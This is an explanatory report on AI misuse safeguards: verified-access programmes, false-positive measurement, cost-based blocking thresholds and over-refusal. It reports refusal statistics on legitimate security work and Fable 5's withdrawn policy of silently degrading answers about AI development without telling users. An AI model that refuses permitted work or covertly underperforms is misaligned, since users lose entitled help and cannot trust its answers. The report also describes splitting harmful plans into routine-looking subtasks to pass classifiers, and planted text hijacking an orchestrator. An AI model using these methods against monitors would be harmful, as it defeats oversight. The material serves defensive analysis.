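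Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking whether a vulnerability is real. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. The programme applies to recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not to Fable, so a team whose agents run on Fable would have to switch models to use it.

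| Programme | Who can apply | Main conditions for automated use |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | An approved API project with Daybreak enabled |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, and stronger access controls |
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | An assigned workspace, and no static or long-lived API keys from 15 December 2026 |
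| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | An assigned workspace with API keys turned off |

Approval doesn't cover everything a customer runs. According to OpenAI's help page, Daybreak is off by default, and Blue has no effect on its newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Those need Red, which individuals can't apply for. With models from GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, an API request that doesn't specify a Daybreak tier gets the standard safeguards. An approved team could therefore start seeing refusals again after upgrading its model and changing nothing else.

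Automated pipelines face extra conditions because anyone who stole an API key would get the same access. Anthropic is moving customers to a system in which software proves its identity and receives a short-lived token. Access applies only to API traffic from assigned workspaces, according to Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console*. In Red Team Access, every administrator of the organisation counts towards the limit of 75 users. If the organisation exceeds that limit, every workspace loses access until the number comes down, so appointing one more administrator could interrupt an overnight job.

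The programmes also exclude many companies that build agents for other people. Daybreak customers aren't allowed to use Daybreak for customer-facing products, but OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a separate partner programme for those products. Anthropic accepts applications for services in which its customer's own staff operate Claude, and for defensive products whose users can't direct the model. It doesn't yet accept products that let users write their own prompts, which rules out most general coding agents.

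Access for life scientists has widened since the summer. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* still limited biology and chemistry researchers to Opus-class models, although the first participants had joined a new access programme. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* now invites life-science researchers to apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval for security work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards, so a team that does both kinds of work has to deal with two sets of rules.

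OpenAI gives biology researchers access to its models through several routes. It offers its mainline models to vetted organisations through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, and it has a separate model for life-science research, GPT-Rosalind. API access to GPT-Rosalind requires separate approval and isn't included in the plan for academic labs, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. A university lab on that plan therefore can't build the model into its own automated pipeline. A further scheme is open only to select institutions with service agreements. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which describes that scheme, OpenAI acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

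Verified users still run into false alarms, and Anthropic warns them to expect some refusals and classifier blocks on permitted work. In an email that a recipient posted online, Anthropic (2026) tells approved users who are blocked to check that they are using the right organisation ID and that the work is within their approved scope, then report the block through a special form. Neither company appears to have published false positive rates for verified users.

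### What an operator can do

The company that runs an agent can't retrain its provider's classifier, but it can measure how often that classifier flags the company's harmless work. It could collect a random sample of requests and tool outputs, including delegated instructions and subagents' reports, from jobs that people have confirmed were harmless. It could then run the sample through the monitors before and after changing a model, a tool or a monitor. General benchmarks can't replace this test, because some detectors in Liu's results rarely flagged emails or web pages but flagged many tool outputs.

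With small samples, a team will miss most real improvements. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the false positive rate from 2% to 1%, it would need about 2,300 separate requests before the change and another 2,300 after it. Replaying the same requests both times reduces the number needed. The team also needs a separate test with known attacks to measure how much misuse the monitor misses. It should run that test only on monitors it operates, unless the provider has agreed, because sending attacks to a provider's live service could get the account suspended.

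Logs are more useful if they distinguish between kinds of block. For each block, a team could record which monitor acted, what category it assigned, which agent was affected, and whether the monitor judged the action or failed to return a verdict. Twenty cyber flags on one subagent may need a different remedy from twenty permission denials for the same server.

Disconnecting tools that a job doesn't use takes little effort and keeps their names and descriptions out of every request. The direct evidence that this reduces false alarms is thin, and consists mainly of Famulare's suspicion that the names of his health-data servers set off the biology classifier. Disconnecting unused tools is worth doing anyway, because it also limits what a hijacked agent can do. The monitor still gets an accurate account of what the agent can do and has been asked to do, so this differs from disguising a request.

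The most promising step for permission classifiers is to define what is trusted and what is authorised. In Claude Code, adding an organisation's own repositories and storage to the list of trusted places should stop the classifier from flagging routine uploads as leaks. But if the list includes a storage folder that outside contractors can read, the classifier may allow a real leak. Organisations can also specify actions that the classifier must never approve, even at a user's request, though each of these rules will block some legitimate actions.

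OpenAI similarly advises Daybreak customers to specify which systems and actions are authorised, enforce those limits with permission profiles and a sandbox, and adapt Codex's review policy to their work. For agents that can take sensitive security actions, OpenAI recommends checking every proposed tool call against the approved scope, pausing ambiguous calls for a person to decide, and denying actions when the reviewer is unavailable. That last rule will stop some harmless jobs during an outage, so a team would need someone on call or a way to resume those jobs later.

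Reporting a monitor's mistakes gives the provider examples for improving it. For an unexpected block under Daybreak, OpenAI asks for the exact message, the model, the product, the time, the request ID if there is one, and a short redacted description of the task. An agent's software can save most of this automatically when the block happens, which is easier than reconstructing it later from a subagent's report that it found nothing.

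## How much legitimate work should be blocked to stop misuse?

Changing a monitor's threshold usually reduces either false alarms or missed misuse but increases the other, so the right setting depends on how much harm each does.

### Weighing the two errors

There is a standard rule for this choice. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, states it as picking the decision with the lowest expected cost. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_fp the cost of blocking a benign request, and C_fn the cost of allowing a harmful one. Blocking is a mistake only if the request is benign, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_fp. Allowing the request has an expected cost of p × C_fn. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

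p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn)

If both errors are equally bad, a monitor should block a request when the probability that it is harmful exceeds 0.5. If a wrongly blocked request instead costs a developer $20 in lost time, while a harmful request that gets through leads to a break-in costing $200,000, that threshold falls to 20 / 200,020, or about one in 10,000.

The table applies these invented costs to groups of 100,000 requests.

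| Share of requests that are harmful | Cost of flagging all | Cost of allowing all | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 2,000 | $2 million | $10 million | Flag |
| One in 50,000 | $2 million | $400,000 | Allow |
| One in 50,000, with a fallback that costs the user only $2 | $200,000 | $400,000 | Flag |

In the first group, flagging is the better choice even though 99.95% of the flags are false alarms.

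The last row shows why a good fallback justifies flagging more requests. If another model can answer almost as well, a false alarm costs less, and the threshold drops to about one in 100,000. Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it launched Fable 5, saying that an answer from Opus 4.8 was "a far better experience than an outright refusal". That is probably true for a single question in a chat. But in an automated job, one flag can leave the agent on the weaker model for an hour, or return an empty answer if nobody has set up a fallback, so $2 may be much too low an estimate of a false alarm's cost.

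Falling back to a weaker model also prevents less harm than refusing, because the attacker gets an answer too. If the weaker model enables half as much damage, flagging the last group prevents only $200,000 of harm, which is also what flagging it costs.

In June 2026, Amazon researchers used a method that got past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Because Opus 4.8 was also the fallback model, sending these requests to it would have prevented almost no harm. Yet the classifier that Anthropic added to block the method also flagged more routine coding. Judged by those requests alone, the classifier's benefit didn't justify the extra false alarms. Anthropic may have had other reasons for adding it, such as protecting against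 more serious jailbreaks or getting the US export controls lifted.

### When the rule gives the wrong answer

The rule requires p to be a real probability. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 20% of the requests it scores at 0.2 are harmful. *To do or not to do* (2021), a paper on decisions where some errors are worse than others, points out that scores that only rank cases aren't enough. Many monitors' scores are clearly not calibrated for agent work. If PIGuard were calibrated, its score of 1.00 for "Password updated." would mean that the message was certainly an attack.

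Even a well-calibrated classifier can overstate the risk if harmful requests are rarer in use than in the data used to calibrate it. Suppose a developer calibrates one on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, but only one request in 10,000 is harmful in ordinary traffic. Harmful and harmless requests are equally likely to score 0.5, so a request with that score still has a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. A score of 0.99 corresponds to a chance of only about 1%. A developer who compared these raw scores with a threshold of one in 10,000 would block nearly everything.

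A developer who knows how common harmful requests are can correct this. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that users of a calibrated classifier for medical tests can work out how to move the threshold when the share of positive cases or the harm from either kind of error changes. But nobody knows exactly what share of requests to an AI model comes from attackers, and that share changes as attackers learn what works.

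Very small probabilities are also hard to check. To be reasonably confident that fewer than one in 10,000 requests with a certain score are harmful, a developer would need to examine about 30,000 of them and find no harmful ones. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes another approach, which is to try many thresholds on labelled examples and keep the one with the lowest total loss from errors. This doesn't need calibrated scores, but it still needs a realistic sample with enough harmful requests.

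For catastrophic harms, the threshold for blocking depends almost entirely on guesses. If misuse in biology could cost $1 billion and a false alarm costs $20, the threshold is a one in 50 million chance of misuse. No classifier can measure a probability that small, so a developer who accepts these figures would block the whole subject. Anthropic did roughly this with biology at launch, though it hasn't said it used a formula.

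The rule also adds up losses as if they all fell on one person. Blocked users lose time so that other people are less likely to be attacked. Some users also lose more than others, since someone who works in global health may trigger the safeguards every day while someone who writes marketing copy may never notice them. The company that sets the threshold bears only part of the losses from blocking and from attacks. It may lose only a few cents of revenue when it blocks a $20 piece of work, which would lead it to block too much. But most of the damage from a cyberattack falls on the victims, which would lead it to block too little. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

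*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) argues that sophisticated participants in scholarly publishing may adapt to a control while ordinary users continue to face its false positives. The same could happen with AI monitors, because attackers can change their behaviour in response to a monitor and most legitimate users don't try to. A given threshold would then stop less misuse over time while blocking about as much legitimate work.

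### The case for broad blocking

Anthropic said in its August announcement that it used broad safeguards on Fable 5, blocking almost all biology requests, because misuse in that field "could potentially be catastrophic". It also said its tests showed that the model could give a malicious actor significant help that was unavailable elsewhere.

The evidence for this comes mostly from planning exercises. In one, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports in its system card that the model helped significantly compared with the internet alone, but that the resulting plans, though plausible on paper, faced practical obstacles the model couldn't overcome. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its threshold for replacing scarce experts in developing new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. So there is some evidence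 that the model helps with planning, but the catastrophe itself is a prediction. That isn't a strong objection, since waiting for better evidence would mean waiting for an attack.

Anthropic also argues that people who want to misuse a model can make dangerous work look like research. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against, so a request for help growing it could come from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons programme. A more accurate classifier won't tell the two requests apart if they are worded the same way. Anthropic cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. This is evidence that such actors exist, but not that they have tried to use Fable 5.

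The argument about timing doesn't depend on how likely an attack is. If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back until it had a precise biology classifier, everyone would have kept using older models for weeks or months. Releasing it with a crude classifier gave programmers and lawyers a better model sooner, and biologists lost little compared with a delay because they still had Opus 4.8.

Critics usually compare the release with one that had narrower safeguards, and by that comparison biologists lost a great deal. Which comparison is fair depends on whether Anthropic could have built a better classifier sooner, and outsiders can't tell. The timing argument gets weaker the longer a crude classifier stays in place. Anthropic replaced this one after about two months.

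All of this assumes that the safeguards stop attackers. Anthropic says that outside testers spent over 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful uses, but that the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such protections are "speed bumps rather than barricades" and are unlikely to stop well-resourced attackers. These accounts are compatible, since the safeguards make attacks slower and more expensive, which should deter many people but perhaps not the state programmes that Anthropic is most worried about.

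### What critics say it costs

There is good evidence that safeguards block some legitimate work. In the student competition data described earlier, Campbell and colleagues found that the three models refused 12.2% of requests. The rate was 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 6.6% for Llama 3.3. Across the three models, 43.8% of requests to harden systems against attack and 34.3% of requests to analyse malware were refused, but no requests about reading logs were. These figures don't apply to current classifiers, but they suggest that models refuse legitimate requests most often when the task resembles an attack.

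Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that during his first tests of Fable 5, his routine incident response and forensic work went to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic's July list of benign uses that its classifiers shouldn't block includes incident response.

Anthropic acknowledged that even after the August update, Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development. The safeguards also affected people outside biology. In *Notes on Anthropic's Fable 5*, the software engineer Addy Osmani lists a statistics calculator for clinical trial data and a question about nicotine withdrawal among the requests that went to the weaker model. He is otherwise enthusiastic about Fable 5 and considers the aim of the safeguards reasonable.

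The critics' larger claim is that blocking may help attackers by weakening defenders. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers can avoid safeguards by running open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, while defenders who follow their employers' rules can't escape the restrictions so easily. They would still confine offensive agents to audited test environments, and would use the results to build agents that can only defend.

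Claims that people move to less guarded tools are mostly predictions. Such tools certainly exist. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that safeguards vary greatly by company and by type of risk, and that some can be broken quickly and cheaply. But that doesn't show how many blocked users switch, or how many of those who switch are attackers. The best evidence of switching in the sources above is one supplier's remark that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude.

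The threshold for blocking depends heavily on whether attackers could get equally good help elsewhere, because blocking prevents only the harm they couldn't have caused anyway. If nine in ten blocked attackers could get such help, the expected harm prevented falls by 90%, and the threshold in the first example rises from about one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. This favours blocking only what other available models can't do. Anthropic says it aims to do this for vulnerability finding, but its safety margin also covers many things that other models can do.

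Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose weighing the harms of answering and refusing for each kind of request instead of for a whole subject. Experts rate how much an answer would contribute to an attack, how bad that attack could be, how much expertise the answer supplies, how useful it is to defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. Scanning a private codebase for common vulnerabilities contributes little to an attack. Writing exploits for those vulnerabilities contributes much more, and finding targets and attacking them carries out most of the attack. The web-shop orchestrator's instruction, which asks for flaws and the input an attacker would send, falls between scanning and writing exploits.

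The ratings deliberately ignore what the user says about their purpose. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused a request but complied with a version that had a different introduction and asked for the same actions, and they conclude that stated intent is unreliable. Campbell and colleagues instead want safeguards to analyse intent, because defenders and attackers need the same technical content. Ratings based on content will block some authorised testers, while ratings based on intent will let some convincing liars through. Verified access avoids part of this problem because it establishes the user's identity outside the conversation.

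### Why not exempt prompts written by models?

Letting model-written prompts skip the content classifier would be a mistake, even if those prompts cause false alarms and software could prove that a model had written them.

If the classifier exempted model-written prompts, an attacker could ask an orchestrator for something harmful and have it write the instructions for its subagents. The classifier might catch the original request, but attackers would then write vague requests that an orchestrator turns into specific ones. Under the cost rule, authorship matters only if it changes the probability of harm. Model-written prompts may currently be harmful less often than others, but an exemption would give attackers a reason to use them.

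An orchestrator can also write a harmful instruction even when the user is innocent. In the web-shop job, planted text in the release notes might cause the orchestrator to tell a subagent to collect the project's passwords and upload them. Because a model did write that instruction, proof of authorship would only help it get past the monitor.

Harm can also be spread over several steps that each look routine. *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a paper by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues for a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), tested this in 14 invented company scenarios in finance, security and human resources. A language model wrote a routine-sounding request for each scenario, and an orchestrator split it into three subtasks. Every subtask passed six kinds of classifier, but in 10 of the 14 scenarios the plan as a whole broke company policy.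 In one, the steps were to extract customer records, reformat them and publish them to an online dashboard, which together sent personal data outside the company without the required approval.

Only 44% of scenarios led to such a plan when the researchers wrote the requests themselves. The difference could be due to chance because there were so few scenarios, but it gives no reason to treat model-written requests as safer. Ahad and colleagues also proved that improving a classifier that reads one subtask at a time can't close this gap. This follows almost directly from their definitions, since a check on single steps can't detect harm that exists only in their combination.

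They recommend checking the whole plan before any subagent starts. This check, combined with rules that track where data goes, caught all ten confirmed cases and raised no false alarms on eight benign plans. Neither result is strong evidence. A case counted as confirmed only if the plan check had flagged it, which guaranteed a perfect detection rate. With only eight benign plans, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 37%.

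Linder and colleagues cite an espionage operation that Anthropic reported in November 2025 as a real case in which many requests, each contributing little to an attack, added up to a serious one. They conclude that developers need to rate individual prompts but also need controls that assess multiple prompts together.

These cases are a reason not to grant an exemption, but they don't justify making each check stricter. If every step is routine, a stricter classifier can't catch the misuse without also blocking routine work. Giving the monitor more context would work better. If it received the user's original request and the orchestrator's plan along with the delegated instruction, it could check the combination for harm, and might also recognise that a blunt instruction belongs to an ordinary job. Anthropic uses a slower version of this approach with the Fable 5 traffic it stores, which,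 according to its launch announcement, helps it defend against attacks that span many requests.

### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, its announcement listed three kinds of request that would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The system card described a fourth category, requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train one. Fable 5 would still handle these requests itself, but it would give less effective help without telling the user.

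*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. The passage named three possible methods: changing the prompt, adding a signal to the model's internal activity to steer its behaviour, and adding a small set of trained weights. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

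Anthropic limited this work because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but it expected some developers to ignore them. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's later explanation for the secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, so Anthropic could release it quickly "with very few false positives".

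Critics objected within hours. Some opposed the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while holding others back, which would increase the imbalance of power. Others objected mainly to the secrecy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, called the restriction "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

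The secrecy also worried people who weren't building frontier models. Jonathon Ready runs a small travel app and trains some of its ranking models himself. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), posted on the day of the release, he wrote that after a bad answer he couldn't tell whether the model was confused, the problem was unsolvable or a hidden restriction had taken effect. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that AI safety researchers were hesitant to use Fable for the same reason, since much of their work resembles frontier development.

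Anthropic quickly reversed the policy, telling reporters by 10 June that it would make the limits visible and revising the system card on 11 June. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and developers using the API would get a reason for the refusal. Anthropic apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", but it kept the restriction, which Willison would have preferred it to drop. A spokesperson warned Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

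### Narrow and hidden, or wide and visible?

An attacker can send a classifier many versions of a request, note which ones it flags, and keep changing the wording until one gets through. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* cites a method from the UK AI Security Institute that found universal jailbreaks against Anthropic's classifiers in this way. A classifier whose flags are visible therefore needs a wide safety margin. If the only sign of a flag is a slightly worse answer, the attacker learns much less from each attempt, and the developer can use a narrower margin.

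At 0.03%, a hidden safeguard would affect 300 requests in a million. Suppose, using invented numbers for illustration, that 30 of those are false alarms, and that a visible version would need to flag 3,000 requests to be equally robust, of which 2,730 are false alarms. The hidden version then does less harm to legitimate users unless each of its false alarms is more than 91 times as harmful as one from the visible version.

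A false alarm could easily do more harm when the system secretly weakens its answer than when it shows a notice. A user who sees a notice can rephrase the request, use another tool or complain, but a user who gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it for weeks. In an automated job, a subagent could return weakened code to its orchestrator, and the logs would contain no stop reason or denial for a team to count. Hidden limits also do harm that the false positive rate doesn't measure, because people whose requests were never flagged start to doubt the answers they get.

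Users can't report errors they don't know about. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that complaints about visible blocks have helped Anthropic make its classifiers more precise, and that a hidden safeguard could become broader without anyone outside noticing. One commenter on the post reported being visibly switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper, and said the work was so good that they wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notice. Under the hidden policy, a mistake like that would probably have gone unreported.

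One question in the same post is why Anthropic didn't also hide its cyber and biology safeguards, if hiding makes them more robust. A possible answer is that hidden errors would be more dangerous in those areas. A developer who asked for a security review and got a deliberately incomplete one might release vulnerable software, believing it was safe. After a refusal, she would at least know to have someone else check.

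The additional false positives from the visible version may also have been partly temporary, since frontier model development was among Anthropic's categories with the fewest false positives by September 2026. Without published rates, outsiders can't compare the visible version's results with the "very few" false positives Anthropic had expected from the hidden one.
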